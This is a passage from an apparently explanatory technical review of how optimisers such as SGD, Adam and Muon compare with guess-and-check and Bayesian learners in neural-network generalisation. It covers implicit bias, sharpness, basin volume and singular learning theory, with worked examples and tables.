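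The depth theorem assumes a true matrix of rank one and norm one, no activation function, and a prior that rescales each product to norm one. Depth helps here because it favours matrices like the true one. Berchenko gives an example where depth would not help. In a random ReLU network of fixed width without constant terms, every layer has some chance of outputting only zeros, after which all later layers do the same. With enough layers, the network almost certainly outputs zero for every input, which is simple but rarely useful. This may partly explain why Peleg and Hein found that depth made guessing worse on images.

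Alexander and colleagues checked both results on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. They drew 100 million random weight settings for each trial on width and a billion for each trial on depth. Guessing got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict, while gradient descent mostly did well regardless of width or depth. But when the true matrix had rank two, gradient descent did worse at larger depths because it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the true one.

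### How much depends on the starting scale

Alexander and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues to show that gradient descent does better than guessing in wide factorisations. For two factors without an activation function, the theorem shows that gradient descent nearly recovers the true matrix, with a probability that approaches one as the width k grows. However, the starting weights must be extremely small. Their permitted variance falls as k^(−13.5), so doubling the width lowers it by a factor of more than 11,000.

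The experiments have the same asymmetry. Guess and check drew its weights at the ordinary scale, but in the experiments on width, gradient descent started from weights a thousand times smaller than the default. This made the starting product of two factors a million times smaller.

We can work out what happens without this difference. Let G be the slope of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. It is a combination of the training measurements. A small gradient step with step size η changes the product by about

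−η(W₂W₂ᵀG + GW₁ᵀW₁),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If the factorisation is very wide and starts at the ordinary scale, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ are both close to multiples of the identity matrix. The product then moves almost exactly along G, and the unmeasured directions keep their random starting values. Gradient descent therefore gives nearly the same distribution as guess and check, and its advantage disappears.

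In the 2 × 2 example, both learners would predict a random last entry with mean 0 and some variance s, so the expected squared error would be 4 + s. Making the starting weights smaller first removes the variance. If the factorisation is still wide enough for the approximation to hold, gradient descent then predicts about 0, and the error is about 4. Gradient descent settles on a nearly rank-one matrix and predicts about 2 only when the starting weights are so small for the width that they must grow a great deal.

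A smaller scale would also change guess and check. The density of a normal prior with variance ν falls as exp(−|w|²/2ν), so at a fixed width a tiny ν concentrates the posterior on the smallest weights that fit. In this model, small weights favour low rank. This would be very hard to test by experiment, because draws from such a prior would almost never fit the data. The width theorem doesn't settle the question either, because the constant in its 1/√k bound depends on the prior's variance, which would have to shrink with the width.

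The proof shows that gradient descent from tiny weights beats guessing from an ordinary prior. Much of the measured gap probably comes from this difference in scale, and the proof does not show that gradient descent would still do better if both methods used the same distribution.

### What a guarantee for SGD would need

To carry the basic guarantee over to SGD, we need to limit how much more often SGD lands on bad solutions than the posterior does. Suppose that SGD fits the data and that, for every training set, its chance of returning a bad network is at most M times the posterior's. Its expected chance is then at most

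M · exp(−en) / p.

To keep this below 1%, M must be at most 0.01 · p · exp(en). The table shows the result for the earlier example, with p = 10⁻³⁰ and e = 1%.

| Training examples | Bound for guess and check | Largest M that keeps SGD below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | none |
| 7,000 | 40% | none |
| 8,000 | 2 in 100,000 | about 550 |
| 10,000 | 4 in 10¹⁴ | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10⁵⁷ | about 7 × 10⁵⁴ |

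With enough data, the guarantee could hold even if SGD favoured bad solutions by a very large factor, M. A factor of a million would require only about 1,400 extra examples. But M may grow with the training set, and if it grows as fast as exp(en), more data never helps.

The condition is one-sided, so it doesn't limit how strongly SGD can favour good solutions. SGD did better than the posterior in Peleg and Hein's experiments with standard starting weights, but worse in Mingard and colleagues' test with random labels. Neither study could measure M for solutions that the posterior almost never produces.

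*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for Langevin dynamics, which adds equal noise in all directions. It assumes infinitesimal steps and compares the trained weights with the prior instead of the posterior. If training makes every set of weights at most K times as likely as the prior does, the chance of ending on a network that fits the data and has error e or more is at most K · exp(−en), with K taking the place of 1/p.

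To bound K, let L be the training loss and β one over the temperature. If training starts from the prior and includes a matching penalty on large weights, the density of its steady state is the prior times exp(−βL)/Z, where Z makes the total probability one. At the start, the ratio of the current density to the steady-state density is Z · exp(βL). Further training can never raise the largest value of this ratio, by a result similar to the second law of thermodynamics. The steady-state density is at most 1/Z times the prior, because the loss is never negative. Multiplying the two limits removes Z and gives

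K ≤ exp(β · largest starting loss).

This holds at every moment of training, so it doesn't matter whether the weights have had time to cross between basins. A second version of the result needs only the average starting loss L₀. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the expected gap between test and training error is at most

√[(βL₀ + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For a classifier with two classes, 50,000 examples, a starting loss of 0.69 and δ = 1%, the gap is at most 19 percentage points if β is n/10. If β is n, the value at which this kind of training samples from the ordinary posterior, the bound is 59 points, which is useless with two classes. In small experiments, Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the training error plus the bound stayed below 50%, though they describe the bounds as not very tight.

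Plain SGD does not meet the conditions. It has no noise in many directions, so the weights can end up in a region to which the prior gives zero volume, which makes K infinite. Its steady state also has no known formula except in simple cases, and ordinary step sizes change it further. SGD may still generalise well when K is infinite, because only a bias towards bad solutions does harm, but a guarantee for SGD has to come from a more detailed account of which solutions it tends to reach.

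## Implicit bias, or which solution a gradient method chooses

In some simple models, we can calculate which of the many solutions gradient descent will reach. That solution depends on the loss function, the scale of the starting weights and the step size. Random-guess and Bayesian learners share only some of gradient descent's biases, and even other gradient methods, such as Adam, can reach different solutions.

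### Implicit bias and other preferences

Implicit bias is a training method's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. It differs from the architecture's bias, which also affects guess and check, and from explicit penalties such as weight decay. Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss, so among solutions that fit equally well, those with smaller weights have a lower total loss. A normal prior centered at zero gives a Bayesian learner the same preference.

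In the earlier two-weight example, very weak weight decay would eventually bring the weights to about (2, 1) from any start, whereas plain gradient descent gets there only from some starts, such as zero. To isolate implicit bias, an experiment must keep the architecture, data and loss (including any penalty) the same and change only the training method.

### Maximum margin

Unlike squared error, the usual classification loss can't reach zero at finite weights. For a linear classifier with score w·x and labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x)). Once every training example is on the right side of the boundary, scaling up the weights still lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. Only their direction affects the classification. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this direction converges to that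 of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, for any starting point and any small enough step size.

Suppose there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1, and the boundary has to pass through the origin. Any two positive weights classify both examples correctly. With the loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores, gradient descent from zero with very small steps gives

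w₁ = ln(1 + t), w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t),

where t is the number of steps times the step size.

| t | Loss | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ / w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 7.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 14.5 | 0.53 |

The maximum-margin separator has a ratio of 0.5, which puts both examples 0.89 from the boundary. Gradient descent approaches it because each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by about e^(−score), so the examples with the lowest scores soon account for nearly all of the gradient. The direction converges very slowly, with an error that typically falls only like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

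The bias can change predictions long after the training error reaches zero. The classifier gets both training examples right from the first step, but its score on the new input (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which is negative until t = 2 and positive from then on.

Guess and check with a standard normal prior has no such preference. It accepts any two positive weights, so it gives the input (1, −1) each label half the time. It does gain the preference if accepted draws must also have a very low loss. A loss below 10⁻⁶ requires w₁ to be at least 13.8 and w₂ at least 6.9. Weights this large are so rare under the prior that nearly all accepted draws would lie just above these minimums, close to the maximum-margin direction. Fewer than one draw in 10⁵⁰ would be accepted, so this matters only in theory.

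Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and the end, the size of the last layer's weights doubled and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains why the loss can rise as the error falls, since growing weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident, which increases their loss. But the validation error had already fallen to 9.1% by pass 400, when the training error was 0.07%, so margin growth after that can explain little of the improvement.

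Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without constant terms. To compare weight settings of different sizes, they define a normalised margin, which is the lowest training score divided by the same power of the weights' overall size. They prove that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin increases during training. *Position* (2026) reports that margins also grew in Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR.

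This theorem is weaker than the linear one because the weights approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and in a deep network such a point need not have the largest possible margin. Soudry and colleagues add that many different weight settings can share the maximum margin, so something else must determine which one training reaches. Still, margin growth would help explain why SGD improved Peleg and Hein's guessed networks even though they already had no training errors.

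### The scale of the starting weights

With the logistic loss, a linear classifier's starting point eventually stops mattering, though this may take longer than any practical training run. With squared error, training stops at a finite solution, and the scale of the initial weights can have a lasting effect even if it doesn't change the untrained network's output.

To see this, take a model with four weights that predicts

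(a₁² − c₁²)·x₁ + (a₂² − c₂²)·x₂,

and start all four at the same value s. The untrained model then predicts 0 on every input, whatever s is. Now train it with very small steps on the example from before, with input (2, 1) and target 5.

| Starting value s | Learned coefficient of x₁ | Learned coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

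The slope for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so the a's grow exponentially, and a₁ grows at twice the rate of a₂ because its input is twice as large. If the weights start tiny, they have to grow by a large factor, so a₁ becomes much larger than a₂ and the model ends up using almost only x₁. If they start large, they hardly change relative to their size, so the model behaves like the linear one, as a very wide network with a fixed tangent kernel would, and ends at (2, 1). Small starting weights favour low rank in matrix factorisation for a similar reason.

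At the small end of the scale, a Bayesian learner with a tiny prior variance favours the same solution as gradient descent, as in matrix factorisation, because the smallest weights that fit the data also give coefficients near 2.5 and 0. At the large end, gradient descent returns almost exactly (2, 1), while a posterior with a broad prior spreads over very different coefficients.

### The effect of finite steps

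Theories often replace gradient descent with a continuous descent that follows the slope at every instant. Real steps are longer, and Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out what this changes. To a good approximation, gradient descent with step size h on a loss E follows the continuous path for a different loss,

E + (h/4)·|∇E|²,

which penalises steep places.

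The formula can be checked on the loss ½λw², which has curvature λ. One step multiplies w by 1 − hλ, while continuous descent for the same time multiplies it by e^(−hλ). If hλ is 0.2, these factors are 0.800 and 0.819. The added penalty raises the curvature to λ + hλ²/2, so continuous descent then multiplies w by e^(−0.22), or 0.803, which is much closer to the true step's 0.800. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the known coefficient of this penalty to test a way of measuring implicit regularisation from a network's training path.

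The penalty is zero at every exact solution because the slope is zero there, so it can't favor one exact solution over another. Barrett and Dherin note that it doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima. It changes only the path, which can then end at a different solution. Guess and check doesn't follow a path, so adding this penalty to the loss would not change which exact solutions it returns.

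Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that predicts a·b·x. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits. Continuous gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, but each finite gradient step multiplies it by 1 − h²(ab − 1)², where h is the step size, so the weights become closer in size. The sharpness at a solution is a² + b², which is lowest when the weights are equal. Starting from (3, 0), continuous descent ends at about (3.02, 0.33), with a sharpness of 9.2. A step size of 0.1 lowers this by only about 1%.

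Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to SGD. Averaged over the possible orders of the batches, one pass through the data approximately follows the continuous path for

C + (h/4)·|∇C|² + (h/4)·V,

where C is the loss on the full training set and V is the average squared difference between a single batch's slope and the full slope. SGD therefore also avoids places where the batches disagree. For small batches this last term dominates, and it is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Smith and Le had earlier explained the importance of that ratio by treating SGD as a sampler with a temperature, but this derivation gives the same ratio without one.

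Smith and colleagues tested the formula by training a residual network on CIFAR10 at a learning rate of 1/512, which is too low for the best test accuracy. Adding the penalty explicitly raised the accuracy significantly. The penalty worked best at the strength the formula gives for a learning rate of 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the penalty. This supports the formula, but the derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small. At a learning rate of 1/64 that product was about 24, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could also matter.

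*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that Adam's finite steps create a bias that depends on the sum of the slopes' absolute values instead of their squares. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, this bias can penalise the sum or, more typically, make it harder to reduce.

### Sharpness and the stability limit

Near a minimum with sharpness λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ in the sharpest direction. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and gradient descent can't settle at that minimum.

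In the a·b·x model, the sharpness limit is 8 at a step size of 0.25, so gradient descent cannot settle at the solution with sharpness 9.2. Starting from (3, 0), it jumps back and forth across the valley for several steps and then settles at about (2.34, 0.43), where the sharpness is 5.7. This change is much larger than the one the finite-step penalty produced at a step size of 0.1. The function is the same at both endpoints, though, so the limit affects only the weights in this model.

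Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that full-batch training of neural networks typically reaches this limit. The sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays near it, while the loss continues to fall overall. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes 2026 work by Wang and Roberts, who argue that such instabilities steer training towards flatter regions by rotating the directions of greatest curvature.

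*Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the learning rate limits sharpness. If SGD were jittering around a fixed minimum, as in Mandt and colleagues' analysis, a lower learning rate would reduce the jitter but leave the sharpness unchanged. The paper took a network that SGD had trained to forecast share-price volatility and continued its training at both the old learning rate, about 0.05, and a tenth of that rate. At the old rate, the sharpness stayed at its earlier level. At the lower rate, it rose from about 29 to 85 while the loss kept falling. Both values were below the full-batch limit of 2/η, which was about 40 at the old rate and 400 at the lower one, but the rise still shows that the old rate had been keeping the weights out of sharper regions. With Adam and Muon, some networks responded weakly or not at all to the lower rate.

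Random-guess and exact Bayesian learners have no step size, so this limit does not apply to them. They may still favour flat solutions if those solutions fill more volume, but that preference would not depend on a learning rate.

### Whether the noise in SGD matters

The extra penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for SGD comes from differences between the batches' gradients, and it doesn't require randomness. If SGD goes through the batches in a fixed order and then in reverse, it follows the modified loss to the accuracy of their analysis, without averaging over random orders. This effect is separate from any help SGD's noise could give by randomly moving the weights out of bad solutions.

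They also ran an experiment to separate the effect of step size from that of temperature. Instead of taking one step on each batch, they took n smaller ones. For a given total movement per batch, this leaves the temperature unchanged but divides the finite-step penalty by n. On CIFAR10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, even though taking 16 steps meant making 16 times as many updates. Accuracy still fell as n increased when they tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each n. So the temperature can't be what controls generalisation for this network.

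In a 2022 paper, *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR10 with full-batch gradients instead of random batches. They matched SGD's test accuracy after adding explicit regularisation and adjusting the training procedure. Pakman and colleagues' smallest binary networks did better with full-batch training than with small batches.

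Good generalisation therefore doesn't require noise, at least on these image tasks. Small batches often help in ordinary training, but an explicit penalty can apparently replace them. This result weakens explanations in which SGD generalises because its noise makes it sample from a posterior. It doesn't affect the volume hypothesis, which could hold for full-batch training too.

### Different optimisers as a test

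Because the posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, it can't match two optimisers that lead to different kinds of solution. Suppose a network ends up with some property in 70% of runs with SGD and 40% with Adam. The posterior probability of that property must differ from at least one of these rates by 15 percentage points or more. Comparing optimisers can therefore show a limit on the accuracy of any theory that ignores the optimiser, without sampling from the posterior.

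Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed. Speed would be the main difference between successful methods if the loss had a single minimum, but neural networks have many minima, so the optimiser also helps determine which functions a network can learn in practice. Pascanu and colleagues point out that larger networks have more minima close to the starting weights, which gives a local search more chance of finding a solution with small weights. A method that doesn't search locally would lack this advantage, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check.

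To illustrate the argument, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which takes into account how changing one weight affects the slope for another. They tuned each method separately and ran all three from the same ten sets of starting weights. Shampoo had the best average accuracy at the end because it forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. They describe the examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proof, and concede that changing the network's parametrisation might achieve the same effects.

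### Learning features one by one or together

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a fast recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. An update matrix is a sum of perpendicular directions with different strengths, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal.

The theory concerns linear networks with two layers and tiny starting weights. Suppose the target has two components, with strengths 4 and 1. Under continuous gradient descent, each learned strength σ grows at the rate 2σ(s − σ), where s is its target. If both start at one millionth, the strong component is half learned at time 1.9, when the weak one is still below 0.0001. The weak one is half learned only at time 6.9. Under a simplified version of Muon, both strengths grow as t² until they reach their targets, so the weak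 component is fully learned at time 1 and the strong one at time 2. The two methods' time scales aren't comparable, but we can compare the order in which they learn the components. SGD finds a simple approximation first and then adds to it, while Muon learns all the components together.

To see what this does to a real classifier, the experimenters added a bright pixel to every MNIST image, in a position that indicated the digit. A network could then learn the digit's shape, the pixel or both. They used the best of several learning rates for each optimiser. SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer than Muon did. When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD network still mostly classified the image by its shape, whereas the Muon network mostly used the pixel.

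This ranking reversed as the experimenters made the pixel brighter. SGD went from doing better than Muon on images without the pixel to doing worse, because the pixel had become the stronger feature. The same reversal happened when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. This suggests that whether SGD is more likely to rely on such misleading cues depends on which feature is stronger, whereas earlier papers had claimed that its preference for simple solutions makes it more likely to do so.

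Another task tested whether a network learns a rule that several cases share. A small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. With SGD, it did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, which it had been trained on. With Muon, Adam or AdamW, it failed. SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to the usual classification loss, normalised the internal signals or added the layers that most transformers have between their attention layers. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a network generalises to new cases, but it is poor evidence that SGD would do better in a large language model.

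### Equal error, different functions

In the experiments on share-price volatility, the optimiser had little effect on accuracy but did affect which function the network learned. Cortesi and colleagues trained four types of network with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination. They then trained each combination 13 times and tested it on 564,795 observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average error. That doesn't prove the errors were equal, since some combinations varied a lot from run to run.

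They then trained the networks again from shared starting weights, with the examples in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimisers, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs of a single optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer. Two optimisers' predictions typically differed by 5% to 17% of the average forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Such differences can matter in practice. Two of the networks gave trading strategies with nearly the same risk-adjusted return before costs, but one required about 55% more trading.

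The data readily allowed such differences. Volatility is hard to predict, and a simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks, so many different functions were about equally good. On a task with clearer answers, networks with equally low error would have to agree on most inputs.

Separate tuning also makes it harder to attribute the differences to implicit bias alone. In the plain fully connected network, tuning selected a weight decay of 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon. The two optimisers apply weight decay differently, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but this explicit penalty may have caused part of the difference. A cleaner test would match the effective strength of the penalty as well as the starting weights.

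Two optimisers can also seem to differ only because one is further along in training. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing networks at the same training loss. They varied an exponent that gradually turns SGD with momentum into Adam by rescaling the step for each weight. At equal training loss, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, but the exponent still changed how the updates were distributed over the network. On CIFAR-100, a higher exponent lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. The learning-rate result doesn't contradict the work on finite steps, because Zhang and colleagues measured the distribution of updates, not the sharpness of the final solution.

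## The volume, degeneracy and connection of basins

Gradient descent has biases that depend on the optimiser, the step size and the starting weights. A theory based on basin volume can still predict where gradient descent ends up if these biases roughly follow the sizes of the basins. That condition is hard to test, partly because basin size can be defined in several ways.

### What makes a basin large

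A basin is a connected region of low loss, and its volume is the prior probability of that region. Flatness is how slowly the loss rises around one solution. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given training method ends in the basin, and most of those points can have a high loss. The total volume of a function includes every weight setting that computes it, across all basins.

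These measures can disagree even in a model with one weight. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 10. From 0 to 8, the loss slopes down to a valley floor around 4 that is 0.1 wide. From 8 to 10, it slopes down to another floor that is 1 wide. Guess and check finds each floor in proportion to its volume, so it returns a weight from the narrow floor with probability 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from a weight drawn from the same prior, ends there 80% of the time, because the narrow floor's basin of attraction covers everything from 0 to 8.

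The total volume of a function can also be large even when each of its regions is small. If a layer has 10 different hidden units, every solution has 10! = 3,628,800 copies, one for each order of the units, and these copies may lie in many separate basins.

Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the function stays the same. In the earlier model a·b·x, with x = 1 and y = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit and compute the same function, but the sharpness a² + b² is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 likewise leaves every prediction unchanged, so rescaling can make a solution as sharp as one likes. The two solutions of a·b·x both lie on the curve ab = 1, so they belong to the same basin and its volume can't distinguish them. The basin runs on forever and narrows too slowly for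 its area to be finite, so its volume is finite only under a suitable prior, such as a normal distribution.

### Measuring local volume

Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around one trained network. They move the weights in a straight line in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and record the distance r. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and usually stop at 0.01. For a uniform prior over n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. They therefore estimate how much of the prior consists of networks that make nearly the same predictions as the trained one, not how much consists of networks that fit the data equally well.

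The average is very hard to estimate when there are many weights. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but in nearly every random direction its edge is only about 1.4 units from the center. An estimate based on those directions is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often, using gradient statistics that Adam already stores, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates are unlikely with this method, so they treat a higher estimate as a better one, though they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

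Pythia 31M is a language model with about 31 million weights. The chance of drawing an equivalent network from its starting distribution was estimated at one in a number with 360 million digits, or nearly 12 digits per weight.

They also trained an image network to fit its CIFAR10 training images but do badly on a second set of images. This "poisoned" network ended with a smaller local volume than a normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, though, its volume was larger, and it became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would end in either network's region.

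Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training samples from the exact posterior. They find it more plausible that training ends in each basin with probability proportional to the basin's volume, but departs from the posterior within each one. The one-weight example shows how even this weaker claim could fail. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work measure the volume of starting weights that lead to each trained behaviour, which would test the claim directly.

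Straight lines can also miss parts of a curved basin. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes a method by Bae and Jeong that instead estimates the volume of low-loss settings at each distance from a solution.

### Sharp solutions that generalise well

Fan and colleagues studied why training on a small dataset never finds the solutions that a larger dataset gives. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, from 60 images to all 60,000. A network trained on all the images also fits the 60, so it is a solution for the small dataset too. They measured how far each network's weights could move in a straight line before the loss on the small dataset exceeded a threshold.

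The networks trained on 60 images had much larger basins than those trained on the full dataset, but classified only about 68% of test images correctly, compared with 98%. Some of the best solutions to the 60-image problem are therefore sharp and have little volume. A learner that favours volume would miss these solutions, and gradient training on the 60 images also missed them.

More data changes which basin is largest. Nearly all the basins shrank as the dataset grew, but the flat, poor solutions soon stopped fitting the data, so a formerly small basin became the largest. In the basic MNIST network, the greatest distance to the edge of the basin found by training was proportional to the number of images to the power −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data cut the distance to about 28% of its original value. In a network with 100,000 weights, this would divide the volume by a number with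 about 55,000 digits.

The usual link between flatness and generalisation still held for a fixed dataset. Smaller batches gave larger basins and better accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to find flat regions. Adding mislabelled images gave smaller basins and worse accuracy. Flatness can therefore help rank the solutions that ordinary methods find for one training set, but it's a poor guide to all the solutions that exist.

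The pattern for volume had exceptions. On a spiral-shaped dataset and in modular arithmetic, training sometimes found basins smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that such basins may be numerous, since a thousand basins of volume 1 have more total volume than a single basin of volume 100. Because this is possible, measuring individual basins can't refute the volume hypothesis unless someone also counts them.

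### How a Bayesian learner compares basins

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how fast a basin's volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Near a solution, the weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum have a volume of about c·ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/ε), where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two simple examples. For the loss w², the values of w with loss within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. For the loss a²b², the loss is zero at every point on either axis, and λ is again ½ although there are two weights. A bowl with two weights, such as a² + b², has λ = 1. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ shrinks the low-loss area by a factor of 100 for the bowl, but by a factor of only about 7 for a²b² on the square from −1 to 1.

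The learning coefficient λ differs from flatness. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = ½, although the second is 100 times as sharp and has a tenth of the volume at any small threshold. A bowl-shaped minimum in d weights always has λ = d/2. λ is lower at degenerate solutions, where some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Cullen and colleagues emphasise that smoothly re-expressing the weights doesn't change λ. In the a·b·x model, every solution on the curve ab = 1 has λ = ½, whatever its sharpness.

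This leads to a formula for comparing basins. Let L be the lowest average loss in a basin and n the number of training examples. The posterior multiplies the prior by e^(−n·loss), so settings whose loss is more than a few multiples of 1/n above L contribute little. The posterior probability of the basin is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) times the volume within 1/n of the minimum, which shrinks as n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is

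nL + λ ln n,

and the basin with the lowest total gets most of the posterior probability. Watanabe proved a precise version for large n. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error of the averaged Bayesian predictions, measured by KL divergence, is also about λ/n.

Suppose basin A has L = 0.010 and λ = 50, and basin B has L = 0.012 and λ = 20.

| Training examples | Total for A | Total for B | Posterior odds |
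|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,041 | 816 | about 10⁹⁷ to 1 for B |
| 180,000 | 2,405 | 2,402 | about 20 to 1 for B |
| 184,000 | 2,446 | 2,450 | about 75 to 1 for A |
| 400,000 | 4,645 | 5,058 | about 10¹⁷⁹ to 1 for A |

The posterior switches from favouring B to favouring A at about 182,000 examples. With less data, it favours B despite B's higher loss, because B has far more low-loss volume. The formula leaves out the constant c, which depends on sharpness and can move the switch when the amount of data is finite. For example, if B were ten times as sharp in each of 40 directions, its volume would be 10²⁰ times smaller and the switch would come at about 156,000 examples.

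### Why SGD need not make the switch

SGD follows the slope of the average loss, which hardly changes when a dataset grows from 100,000 to 300,000 examples from the same source. With the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, SGD would end in each basin about as often with the larger dataset as with the smaller one. The posterior, however, would move almost entirely from B to A, because it depends on the total loss nL. In terms of Langevin dynamics, the posterior's temperature falls as 1/n, while SGD's stays the same unless someone changes the settings.

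*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD training as only conjectured. Levine calls this connection a central open question.

One obstacle is that SGD can get stuck in a worse basin if it lacks the time or the noise to leave. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a Bayesian theory of how transformers learn to copy earlier parts of their input. The theory agreed with networks trained by Adam only when runs that had got stuck in worse minima were excluded.

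Training can also stop too early within a connected set of solutions. With the loss a²b², gradient descent stays at (0.5, 0) if it gets there, because the slope is zero. As n grows, a Bayesian learner would concentrate near (0, 0), where the axes cross and low-loss settings are most plentiful. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along such degenerate directions because its noise is uneven and depends on the weights.

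Equal noise in all directions would make the weights move again. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies training that starts at a perfect fit, with noise that is weak compared with the slope. In the a²b² example, suppose the weights start on the a-axis. Noise keeps moving b slightly away from zero, and the slope then pushes a towards zero. The average pull towards the origin is 1/|a|, which grows from 1 at a = 1 to 10 at a = 0.1. In the limit of weak noise, the weights eventually get trapped at the origin.

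For more general losses, Larsson finds a similar pull towards more degenerate solutions, which have smaller λ. This pull could plausibly give noisy training on a fixed dataset a preference like the posterior's. However, the result assumes equal noise in every direction and an analytic loss, which excludes most ReLU networks. It describes how the weights should move in the limit but doesn't prove that training converges to this motion. The weights can reach only solutions connected to the starting point by a path of perfect fits, so the result doesn't cover jumps between separate basins such as A and B.

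Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory corrects the posterior for how easily SGD can reach each region. In this theory, the local steady state is proportional to e^(−L/D), where D measures how freely the weights move and depends on λ and a chosen length scale. To test it, they trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. They compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share under the posterior, which they estimated with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The shares differed before the correction but nearly matched after it, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

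This number makes the match look more impressive than it is, because the length scale was chosen to make the theory fit the SGD runs as closely as possible. With only two clusters, for instance, adjusting one exponent could turn odds of 4 to 1 into any other odds in favour of the same cluster. Choosing the scale on one task and testing it on another would give much stronger evidence.

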